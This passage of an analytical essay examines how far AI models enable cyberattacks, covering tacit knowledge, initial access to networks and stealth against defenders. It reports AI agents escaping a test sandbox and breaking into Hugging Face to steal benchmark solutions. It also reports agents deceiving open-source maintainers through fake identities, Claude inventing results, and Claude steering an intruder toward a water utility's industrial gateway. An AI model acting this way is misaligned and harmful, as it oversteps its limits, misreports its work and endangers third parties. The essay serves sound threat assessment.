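Three of the caveats bear on tacit knowledge. With a narrow goal, the model doesn't have to decide what is worth taking or when it has enough. Without real users, there are no habits to learn, such as which manager never logs in on a Friday. A network without old systems has fewer odd machines on which tools fail for reasons nobody remembers, though old systems also tend to be easier to break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against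 reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its September tests of GPT-6 Astra. This seems to conflict with AISI's results, but the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had stronger controls than The Last Ones but lacked several protections that a very careful company would have.

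### What people still did in the GTG-1002 campaign

Real operations show which tasks attackers still do themselves. The best-documented is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that its coding agent, Claude Code, did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

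The human operators chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. They also stepped in at a few points in each operation to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. So they kept much of the judgement about where to go next and when to stop, though it took little of their time.

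Anthropic's account doesn't show whether Claude couldn't make those decisions well or the operators didn't want to delegate them. A government that spies on other governments has reasons to keep a person in charge of the risky steps, just as a bank has a person approve large payments even when software could do it well.

Claude's false reports are better evidence of a real deficiency. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The 2025 model didn't have enough of an experienced intruder's sense for results that look too good. The operators therefore had to check its claims, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

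Models should be able to overcome much of this deficiency by testing what they find, though, because trying a credential shows whether it works. On Zero Energy, a model had to produce the right piece of secret data to succeed, so claiming success wasn't enough. The Astra models still solved every completed run, so any false findings they may have produced didn't stop them. A model has no such simple test for whether a stolen document is important, because that depends on what the reader already knows and why they wanted it.

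Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, are sceptical of how much such cases prove. They point out that the attackers in Anthropic's account automated ordinary open-source tools rather than inventing new methods, and cite a rebuttal suggesting a high failure rate.

Even so, orchestrating ordinary tools takes know-how of its own. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, compared GTG-1002 with other attackers who had misused Claude. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and dozens of attackers rated as medium risk each used about as many. But the analysis gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100, mainly because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. That software contained some of the operators' expertise, so anyone who obtained a copy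 would get part of the benefit without having to learn the skills themselves.

### What attackers ask Claude to do

GTG-1002 was unusual. To see what attackers more commonly do, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. 69% of the attackers had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and 64.7% had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement.

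The figures fit the argument from tacit knowledge if attackers gave the model the programming and did the work inside live networks themselves. But the figures would be much the same if most attackers never got into a network, or if they moved around inside with older tools that worked well enough. Anthropic can see what people ask of Claude but not what else they do.

In the second half of the year, capability development fell by 12%, while account discovery, which attackers do once they are inside a network, rose by 8.9%. The share of attackers with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase, but they also saw more attackers of low and moderate skill using Claude in live operations.

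In Anthropic's analysis, an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. If know-how were still decisive, one might expect a stronger correlation. But the score measures how worrying a case looks, not whether an attack will succeed. The sample also includes only accounts with enough malicious activity for Anthropic to analyse in detail, so it probably leaves out beginners who tried Claude briefly, got nowhere and gave up.

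### Beginners on the crime forums

Hughes and colleagues looked where such beginners are more likely to appear. Their academic study was the source of reports in 2026 that coding assistants mostly help criminals who are already skilled. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Their main sample was 97,895 threads that touched on AI, all started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

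Researchers found little sign that AI had lowered the barrier to entry for cybercrime. Skilled criminals used coding assistants much as ordinary programmers do, to check for errors and to generate snippets they would once have copied from elsewhere. Beginners got little out of the assistants, because ready-made attack scripts already did what they wanted. Most cybercrime depends on tools made by others and on dull administrative work, such as managing customers and turning the proceeds into cash, rather than on original programming. AI had made more difference to work that was already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts.

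Beginners also learn from each other. Hughes and colleagues think people have overstated AI's role as a hacking instructor, partly because they found that newcomers to the forums value friendship and belonging as much as technical knowledge. Similarly, the laser builders Collins described needed contact with people who had already succeeded. An AI tutor can explain a technique, but it can't vouch for a newcomer or tell them which seller on the forum is a cheat.

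The researchers' own use of a language model suggests another reason why skill still mattered. They had used one to help sort the threads, and concluded that such tools can largely "only give you what you already know to ask for". They write that criminals on the forums had found the same. A skilled user knows which question to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so the assistant saves time while the user supplies the judgement.

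The evidence has two main weaknesses. It covers the criminal underground but not states or serious organised crime, and people who succeed with a new method may not discuss it on a forum. Most of it also comes from people using chatbots and coding assistants that needed a lot of guidance. A system that can get through Zero Energy on its own needs much less guidance, so knowing what to ask should become less of an advantage.

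In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on his site Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that ability has been separating from skill for decades. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do rested on skill. "Script kiddies", by contrast, ran tools that others had written and understood little of how they worked, so they had ability without skill. Schneier argues that AI is quickly widening this gap, though he accepts that AI systems still do better in the hands of skilled attackers.

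The essay and the forum study conflict less than they seem to, because both describe beginners who get their ability from a finished tool. In the forum data, that tool was usually an old script, because the AI systems of the time still required some expertise from the user. Schneier is describing systems that require very little. If those systems become as convenient as the scripts, beginners will have a reason to switch, though they will still have to deal with customers and the police.

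Schneier also thinks that slow learning has protected society because doctors and engineers, who could do terrible things with what they know, absorb a moral code during their long training. People who get the ability from a machine skip that training. The argument is weaker for hacking, because beginners may learn both their skills and their morals from criminals.

### Which know-how trial can recover

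Know-how that a computer can check quickly no longer looks like much of an obstacle to the best models. This includes repairing a tool on an unfamiliar system, finding out whether a lead goes anywhere and telling a working credential from an invented one. Much of this is debugging, so this part of the gap probably closes as coding improves, with help from training on long tasks. This know-how may also spread quickly. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security, and people who download such a model will get its know-how too.

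Knowledge of a particular organisation is different because attackers can't learn it by practising elsewhere. At the water utility, someone knows that the account called "temp2" belongs to the chief engineer and that the night shift always restarts one server at three. An attacker could guess and test, but wrong guesses attract attention, so reading is often the better method. Staff explain things to each other in e-mails and maintenance notes, so an intruder who reaches these will find much of what is tacit to an outsider already written down. A model that can read ten years of e-mail overnight may be better at this than any human attacker. It would then be held back more by lack of access than by lack of tacit knowledge, though learning how the pumps behave raises further difficulties.

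Some judgements depend on how other people will act, and these are hard to learn by trial and error. An attacker who stops in time rarely finds out how close the defenders were, and one who is caught may never learn which mistake gave them away. The same goes for choosing accomplices or predicting how a government will respond to an attack on its water supply. Results are rare and hard to interpret, as they were for the bomb designers, and AISI's ranges don't measure any of this. A criminal who is content with any careless victim can do without much of this judgement, but a government that wants to attack a particular utility and keep its involvement secret will probably go on relying on experienced people for those decisions.

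## Can skill with code get an attacker in?

Attackers need a way into a network before they can use their skills there. They can exploit a flaw in internet-facing software, use a stolen or guessed password, deceive someone, go through a supplier, or show up in person. Better coding helps a great deal with exploiting software flaws, but it hardly helps an attacker who shows up in person.

### Five ways in

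The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches, which gives a rough idea of how common some of these methods are. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). In that period, 31% of breaches started with a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*), compared with 13% for the abuse of credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). This was the first time in the study's 19 years that software flaws ranked above credentials.

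Verizon's researchers mainly blame this on slow patching rather than on AI that codes well, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, since the average time organisations took to install patches had grown by almost two weeks. The data also come from before the latest AI models, according to the company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

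Coding skill matters most for software flaws. A good coder can find an unknown flaw, or study a newly released patch, work out which mistake it corrects, and attack everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Attackers have more time to exploit a patched flaw if they work faster, and more still if organisations also take longer to install the patch. But the flaw has to be in a machine they can reach. The small water utility may have only three machines that can be reached from the internet. If all three are up to date, the attacker has to find an unknown flaw in one of those three products.

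Coding skill does little to help an attacker guess a random password through a login page. A password of eight random lower-case letters has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. If the page accepts 100 guesses a second, trying them all takes about 66 years, and better code doesn't make the page respond faster. Guessing usually works because people choose obvious passwords or never change the manufacturer's, so a good list of likely passwords helps more than a better program. Coding skill does help attackers write malware that steals passwords. But the passwords have to be real, and Anthropic says some that Claude reported in the GTG-1002 campaign were not.

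To deceive a billing clerk, an attacker needs fluent language and some idea of what the clerk expects to hear. AI systems get their fluency from training on ordinary text, so it improves alongside coding skill without depending on it much. A convincing voice or text message takes very little programming, and BriefGlance's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point*, a summary of the Verizon study, reports that deception by mobile phone has a success rate 40% higher than that of traditional e-mail phishing.

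Attackers can also go through a company that the victim trusts. Outside suppliers had some part in 48% of the breaches, according to BriefGlance. This figure overlaps with the others, because an attacker still has to get into the supplier somehow. The Havex operators reached their victims by tampering with installers on equipment vendors' websites. Coding skill helps an attacker break into the supplier and add code to its software that customers won't notice. But the attacker then reaches only the customers who install the file, and the intended utility may not be one of them.

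Finally, someone can walk in with a memory stick, or pay an employee to do it. An AI system can write the code on the stick but needs a person to carry it in.

### Why tests usually start inside

Most tests of AI hacking, including AISI's larger cyber ranges, don't measure how well models get in, because the testers grant access at the start. Even in Zero Energy, the models could reach some internal services from the start. Tests of exploit writing give the model a flawed program to work on, and tests on industrial equipment commonly give it a controller it can already reach.

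When the chances of each step are multiplied, this sets the chance of access to 1. Suppose a model completes such a range in six runs out of ten, and could get into three out of ten comparable companies from outside. It would complete the whole attack 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). The test measures only the 0.6, the chance of success once inside. If a newer model raises that to 0.9, the testers still don't know whether its chance of getting in has changed.

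Testers have good reasons to use a fixed starting point. It makes results comparable, and a laboratory can't lawfully attack most of what would make a test of access realistic, such as real employees, real suppliers and the forgotten machines of real companies. Testers could simulate an employee, such as a billing clerk, but the result would depend on how gullible they made the clerk. Real attacks and tests that went wrong provide more useful evidence about access.

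### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented real attack of this kind was on a water utility much larger than the small town's. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and the municipal water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February and published their findings in April. They asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the attack on the utility, and Dragos published its report on 6 May.

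The evidence from the Mexican case is unusually good because investigators had material from the attacker's own rented servers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts it with GTG-1002, for which Anthropic released no technical traces that others could check, so independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account. The Mexican material included 1,088 prompts, which led AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. A person was still steering quite closely, with about one prompt for every five commands. Check Point Research attributes the campaign to a single operator and counts nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations as well as the utility.

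Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion and build and run the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries, and that it had banned the accounts.

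The attacker's main tool was a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude, which named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules used publicly known techniques for tasks such as mapping the network, collecting credentials and moving between machines. When something failed, Claude revised the program. A separate system for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, but thinks Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

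It is less clear how the attacker first got into the utility's office network in January. HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems* gives a vulnerable web server or stolen credentials as the likely way in. The work Dragos describes Claude doing came after that, so the case is weak evidence about initial access and much better evidence about the boundary between the office and the plant.

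While exploring the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between a plant's equipment and the office computers. Staff could use it for monitoring and control through a web page on the internal network. The attacker hadn't asked about industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them, but Claude recognised what the server was, rated it a valuable target because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended trying to break into it. This all happened within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network.

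The gateway's web page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and guesses specific to the utility, and directed two rounds of automated guessing, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. None of the guesses worked, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems or gained any view of the utility's industrial operations.

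### Would a stronger model have got through?

The attempt failed because the password wasn't on Claude's lists, and the 17,000 lines of code didn't help without it. The attacker's priorities probably mattered too. Someone targeting the water supply would have had reason to keep trying after two failures, but this attacker had plenty of other data to steal.

A stronger model wouldn't necessarily have guessed the password any better, and no model can guess a long random one. But it might have found the password on the office network, where the attacker already had broad access and an engineer may well have left it in an e-mail or notes. It might also have found an unknown flaw in the gateway's software and got past the login page without a password. Finding such a flaw is coding work, the kind for which OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical several months later.

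So the failure in January 2026 isn't good evidence that a similar attempt would fail now. A login page is a software barrier, and these tend to get weaker as attackers get better at code. But even with the right password, the attacker might not have been able to control the pumps. That would have depended on what the utility had set up the gateway to do and on what the attacker understood about the plant.

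Dragos concludes that current models don't give attackers new industrial capabilities but do make industrial systems more visible to people already inside an office network. Far more intruders know office networks than industrial ones, so a model that points out the gateway could add many attackers to the small group that targets industrial systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice to water utilities, adds that they will have less time to react between the first break-in and an attempt on the plant. Dragos also argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks. That argument is reasonable if the next attacker is more persistent, though Dragos sells monitoring products and prevention worked in Monterrey.

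### Controllers that anyone can reach

Some controllers have no office network in front of them. In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers were looking for such devices. Their advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), covers a widely used family of controllers. Infosecurity Magazine dates the advisory to 19 August and says the activity is probably linked to that month's reports of attacks on US water systems.

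The attackers used internet scanning services to find S7 controllers that were exposed or poorly segmented. Some of the controllers still had their default logins or very little protection. The attackers then had AI write scripts to exploit published flaws, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. These tools could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies list manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the main targets.

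The U.S. agencies believe that the attackers were studying their targets and testing tools to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also describes reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attack scripts require, but they give no figures, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

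Attackers can readily get access to these controllers. They still have to understand some specialised equipment and write a script for it, and AI makes both quicker. Experts similarly said in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that AI saves attackers time and expertise without fundamentally changing how they break in.

But these attackers bypass the access gap by choosing easy victims. A scan will find the utility an attacker wants only if its staff have connected equipment to the internet, and better code doesn't change that. The agencies recommend taking controllers off the internet, which removes this way in. They also warn that some owners don't realise their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor may have remote access to them. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the advisory's lesson had more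 to do with these basic protections than with AI, and advised against giving attackers a path to the critical system.

### Two tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test solutions. They used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to get into its systems, and took solutions from its production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

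This is strong evidence that coding skill can provide access. The agents wanted data that few organisations could have held, so the case comes close to an attack on an assigned target, and they succeeded without the source code of the systems they attacked. But they relied on stolen credentials as well as code, and they had a lot of resources. OpenAI mentions the substantial computing power they spent on getting out, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a secret message board where they worked together.

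GPT-5.6 Sol took part in this intrusion but later failed every run of Zero Energy. The prototype may have done the hardest parts at Hugging Face, or a large live company may offer more ways in than a small hardened range. Hugging Face is also a good target for an attacker skilled with code, because it runs online services that accept files from strangers. A water utility has much less software facing the internet, though it may maintain that software less carefully.

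Agents in an AISI test later that month tried to get in by deceiving people, with less success. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge run 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

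In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can propose a change but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented online identities to press for approval. A maintainer saw that the code was malicious and rejected it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but other agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

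If the attempt had worked, the agent would have compromised a supplier of free software. It could write the code, but it couldn't make the maintainer trust a stranger. One refusal is little evidence of how often this approach would fail, and most of the 19 actions came from a single long effort by one agent. AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. An agent could also approach hundreds of projects and need only one tired maintainer to accept its change. But to improve its chances with each maintainer, it would have to become more believable, and better code would help only to the extent that it made the proposed change look useful and harmless.

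### Segmentation, one-way links and disconnected networks

At a segmented plant, an attacker has to break in again at each boundary, usually by finding a password for whatever guards it or a flaw in it. The American agencies recommend a buffer zone between IT and OT, a second proof of identity for all remote access to OT, and a check for unauthorised routes between the two networks.

An attacker with a 30% chance of crossing each of two independent boundaries has a 9% chance of crossing both. But boundaries are often not independent. If the same administrator's password opens both, or both use the same model of firewall with the same flaw, an attacker who has crossed one will probably cross the other, and the chance of crossing both stays close to 30%. Coding skill helps an attacker cross these boundaries because firewalls and gateways are computers that run software.

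A one-way link is a stronger barrier because it is partly physical. In a typical design, the plant's end has a transmitter that sends light down a fibre and the office's end has only a receiver, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can travel back. The agencies suggest such links, where appropriate, for historians (databases that record a plant's readings over time). An intruder who takes over the office end can read the data, or falsify the office's copy and mislead the managers, but can't send the plant a command through the link, however good the intruder's code is. If the gateway in Monterrey had received its data this way, the attacker would have got only readings, even with the right password.

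A fully disconnected plant has no network link to attack, so a person or a device has to carry the attack in. Researchers generally believe that Stuxnet entered the Iranian enrichment plant on a removable drive. Disconnected plants still need repairs, software updates and files from suppliers, so engineers bring in laptops and memory sticks. An attacker can tamper with these devices or the files on them, which is partly coding work, but then has to wait for an engineer to bring them in.

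The code must also work without further instructions once it is inside. AI attackers then lose much of what makes them effective, because they get no error messages back and so can't learn by trial and error. They have to know beforehand which machines the code will find and how they are set up, which requires drawings, an informant or data stolen from a supplier.

Few small utilities can keep such a strict separation. One engineer may look after several sites and need to adjust a pump from home at night, and a contractor may require remote access in the maintenance agreement. A one-way link blocks both, so the utility may add a two-way connection beside it. An attacker who finds that connection needs only a password or a software flaw to get in.

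## Can an AI attacker stay undetected by defenders who are watching?

An attacker inside the water utility's office network has to hide from the utility's staff until the attack is finished. The attacker also has to hide from the police, and may have left traces with the company that rented out the servers, the firm that handled the payments, and the company whose AI model did the work. An investigator may still identify the attacker years later. Operational security covers both kinds of hiding, but "stealth" here means only hiding inside the network.

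### Why better code may not make an attacker quieter

Attackers on a live network seldom learn what the defenders noticed, so they can't correct their stealth the way programmers correct code. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a program runs and can keep fixing it until it does.

Defenders also adapt. The rules of a programming language change little from month to month, but once a security company recognises an attacker's tool, it can update every customer's software to look for it. The same code that went unnoticed in March may then set off an alarm in April.

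Trial and error, which worked so well for the Astra models on Zero Energy, also becomes riskier when somebody is watching. To take invented numbers, suppose an attack needs 1,000 commands, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of catching a defender's attention. The whole attack would go unnoticed with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. With half as many commands, the probability would be about 37%. This is why an experienced intruder tries to do little.

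Some testers already treat stealth as a skill of its own. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a method for rating the difficulty of simulated attacks, lists six abilities that can each improve independently, and operational security is one of them. Ordinary software engineering isn't on the list, because other benchmarks cover it. Irregular's testers rate each step of an attack on five of the abilities, usually from 0 to 10, and combine the ratings *c* into one score:

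step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

A step's overall score depends mostly on the hardest ability it requires, so a step that rates 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2. Irregular applied this scoring method to a re-creation of attacks by APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, moving to a second computer, scored 3.4, and stealth contributed almost nothing to that score. Collecting files afterwards scored 0.8, mostly because of the need to stay hidden. Better technical skill would therefore help much more with moving to a second computer than with collecting files, although being caught at either step could end the operation.

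### Evasion scores that barely moved

SOLVE+ reflects the judgement of experienced testers, but it doesn't measure whether the abilities improve separately. Irregular's test results are more direct evidence. The company has given several OpenAI models short challenges in three areas, including evasion, which *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines as avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. In the table, the first two columns of average success rates come from *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and the other two from Irregular's later assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

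| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | GPT-5.6 Sol, second assessment | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra was a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways. Irregular reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and that its average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27%. Evasion rose by only one percentage point, which suggests that it isn't mainly a matter of finding flaws and writing exploits.

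The evidence is thin, because the three areas had only 22 short challenges in total and Sol's evasion score differed by five points between the two assessments. But Astra never solved two of the 22. It never failed in the other two areas, so those two must have been evasion challenges.

A 52% success rate may be enough for a criminal with many possible victims, but an attacker who had to evade five independent detection systems, with a 52% chance against each, would get past all of them only about 4% of the time. Irregular also lists operational security and time-sensitive decisions among GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses, and an attacker needs to be good at both once defenders begin to respond.

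### Practising against the alarm

Attackers can get much better feedback when the defence is detection software. Many organisations buy the same products, and an attacker can buy one too, run it on a private machine and see what it reports. Hiding from it is then much like debugging, so this part of stealth should improve with coding skill.

Zero Energy gives this argument some support, because the Astra models succeeded despite automated endpoint protection, software that blocks or reports suspicious activity on each computer. But nobody was there to respond to alarms, so the models may have set off many and still succeeded.

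An attacker can buy a security product and practise evading it, but this won't reveal what the people who read its alarms will notice. A technician at a water utility, for example, may ignore a hundred warnings a day but know that the billing server never sends anything at night.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker against defenders who respond. The study added AI models as defenders to practice networks that normally have none. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models available when the study appeared in April 2026. It was given only a starting point and instructions to be stealthy.

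With nobody defending, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100%. It captured 41% of the "flags" (pieces of data that prove an attacker has reached a machine), or 67 of 164, in one-hour sessions across eight scenarios on a platform called MHBench. The 100% figure is for complete takeovers, including those of two professional training networks.

The defenders had large advantages. On the professional networks, they had plans of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring systems and a 30-minute head start. Real defenders also know their own networks, but they don't usually get a head start. In half of the tests, the defender was also Claude Opus 4.6. In the other half, it was alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

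| Network | Defender | What the attacker took |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 computers | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | On one computer | 4 of 6 |
| | On all computers | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 computers | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | On one computer | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| | On all computers | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 computers in 4 h 11 min |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min |
| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
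| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | Both organisations, in about 48 hours over several sessions |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 computers |
| | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in summary that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0–55%. The 55% seems to come from the attacker taking six computers, compared with eleven when unopposed. But the range leaves out the defenders' worst results. When a defender guarded only one computer, the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini didn't reduce the attacker's success on the company network at all.

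The attacker's zeros on MHBench are weak evidence about stealth, because the defenders won by locking the computers down before the attacker could get established. On the larger network, they made every server unreachable. The score counts only flags, so it doesn't penalize defenders for cutting off the company's own staff as well, though a water utility couldn't defend itself that way for long.

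On the company network, the Opus defender took about two hours to notice the attacker and never contained it. The defender changed the staff's passwords but left the factory passwords on its own monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and, unusually, could see what the defender was doing. It found a new administrator password in a record of the defender's actions, took over the company's user accounts, and won.

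The defender still made the attack take almost three times as long. The drop from eleven computers to six is weaker evidence of the defender's effect, because it uses the attacker's better result from two sessions without a defender. In the other session, the attacker also took over only six computers, after some of the workstations crashed.

The smaller defender noticed the attacker much sooner on this network, after about 20 minutes, but early detection didn't help because the defender left the original passwords in place and then locked itself out of its own machine.

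The defence's clearest success came on the fourth network, which imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the containment, without success. But it also failed against the alias2-mini defender, which never detected it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit strong passwords and other protections that were already in place. Those protections were also there when the attacker compromised the network with no defender, but it had about 48 hours then, compared with less than seven in either defended test. The shorter tests may therefore explain part of the defenders' success, as may luck, since each pairing on the professional networks ran only once.

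The attacker's behaviour reveals more about its stealth than its score does. Despite instructions to be quiet, it scanned networks and guessed passwords so heavily that it set off thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a more careful attacker. Their results also suggest that a model able to take over a network doesn't necessarily become stealthy when asked.

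These results could change, because both sides were AI models that can improve. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attack and defence to improve at the same pace. They cite earlier work, which shares two of their authors, that found no statistically significant advantage for either side in hacking competitions. But defence will keep up only if defenders install the better models. On the company network, where the outcome depended on the defender's skill, the weaker model lost to the stronger one.

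Ranges like these might also help attackers learn stealth. A developer could train a model against AI defenders and reward it for going unnoticed. This would give it feedback that attackers rarely get on real networks. Stealth could then improve quickly, but because of that training rather than better code.

### What remains unproven after Zero Energy

AISI's December results don't show whether the newest models can avoid detection, because Zero Energy had no security team and the models therefore had no reason to try.

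Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as writing that the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". This doesn't rule out that a model could, and many organisations don't have a capable team.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which human defenders detected and stopped, is also a weak test of stealth, because nobody had asked the agents to hide.

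### Finishing before anyone responds

Attackers need less stealth if they can finish before defenders notice the attack and stop it. AISI says, in a passage Mathur quotes, that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any detection or security team. The Opus defender of the healthcare provider and government agency needed 48 minutes in all. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a defender as quick as Opus would have had plenty of time to stop it.

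The water utility may be much slower. Suppose its only IT technician goes home at six on Friday evening and next looks at the alarms on Monday morning. An attack that began as the technician left would need no stealth if it finished before then. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, 15.4 hours, it would end before half past nine on Saturday morning. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, it would end early on Sunday afternoon.

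Coding skill helps with this way of bypassing the gap, because a model that makes fewer mistakes and repairs its own tools works faster. The approach also depends on choosing a victim whose systems nobody is monitoring. Against a defender who responds within the hour, speed can be a disadvantage, because an attacker who does everything at once sets off more alarms in a short time.

Human attackers combine the two approaches. In the re-creation of APT29's attacks, the attacker first sends malware to many targets, takes whatever is easy to reach and accepts the risk of discovery. Irregular explains that the attacker removes the conspicuous first foothold and switches to quieter tools only if a victim looks valuable.

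Speed is most useful for theft and extortion, which an attacker can finish in one night. It is less useful against a treatment works. Assante and Lee expect a long delay between the theft of a plant's data and the attack on its equipment, so the attacker has to stay hidden throughout or leave and break in again.

The NCSC said in a blog post quoted by The Record that attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes, which could overwhelm traditional defences. Defenders are trying to get faster too. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, has drawn up plans for a national system of AI agents to identify threats to services including water and energy. Computer Weekly reports that the system should be running within five years. By AISI's measure, the length of cyber task that AI can complete was doubling about every five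 months in early 2026, so attackers may improve a great deal before the system is ready.

For now, Haigh's advice includes repairing flaws within hours, monitoring continuously, and being able to isolate compromised systems while critical services keep running. Isolating systems this way would take more care than the MHBench defenders showed.

### What the model's provider can see

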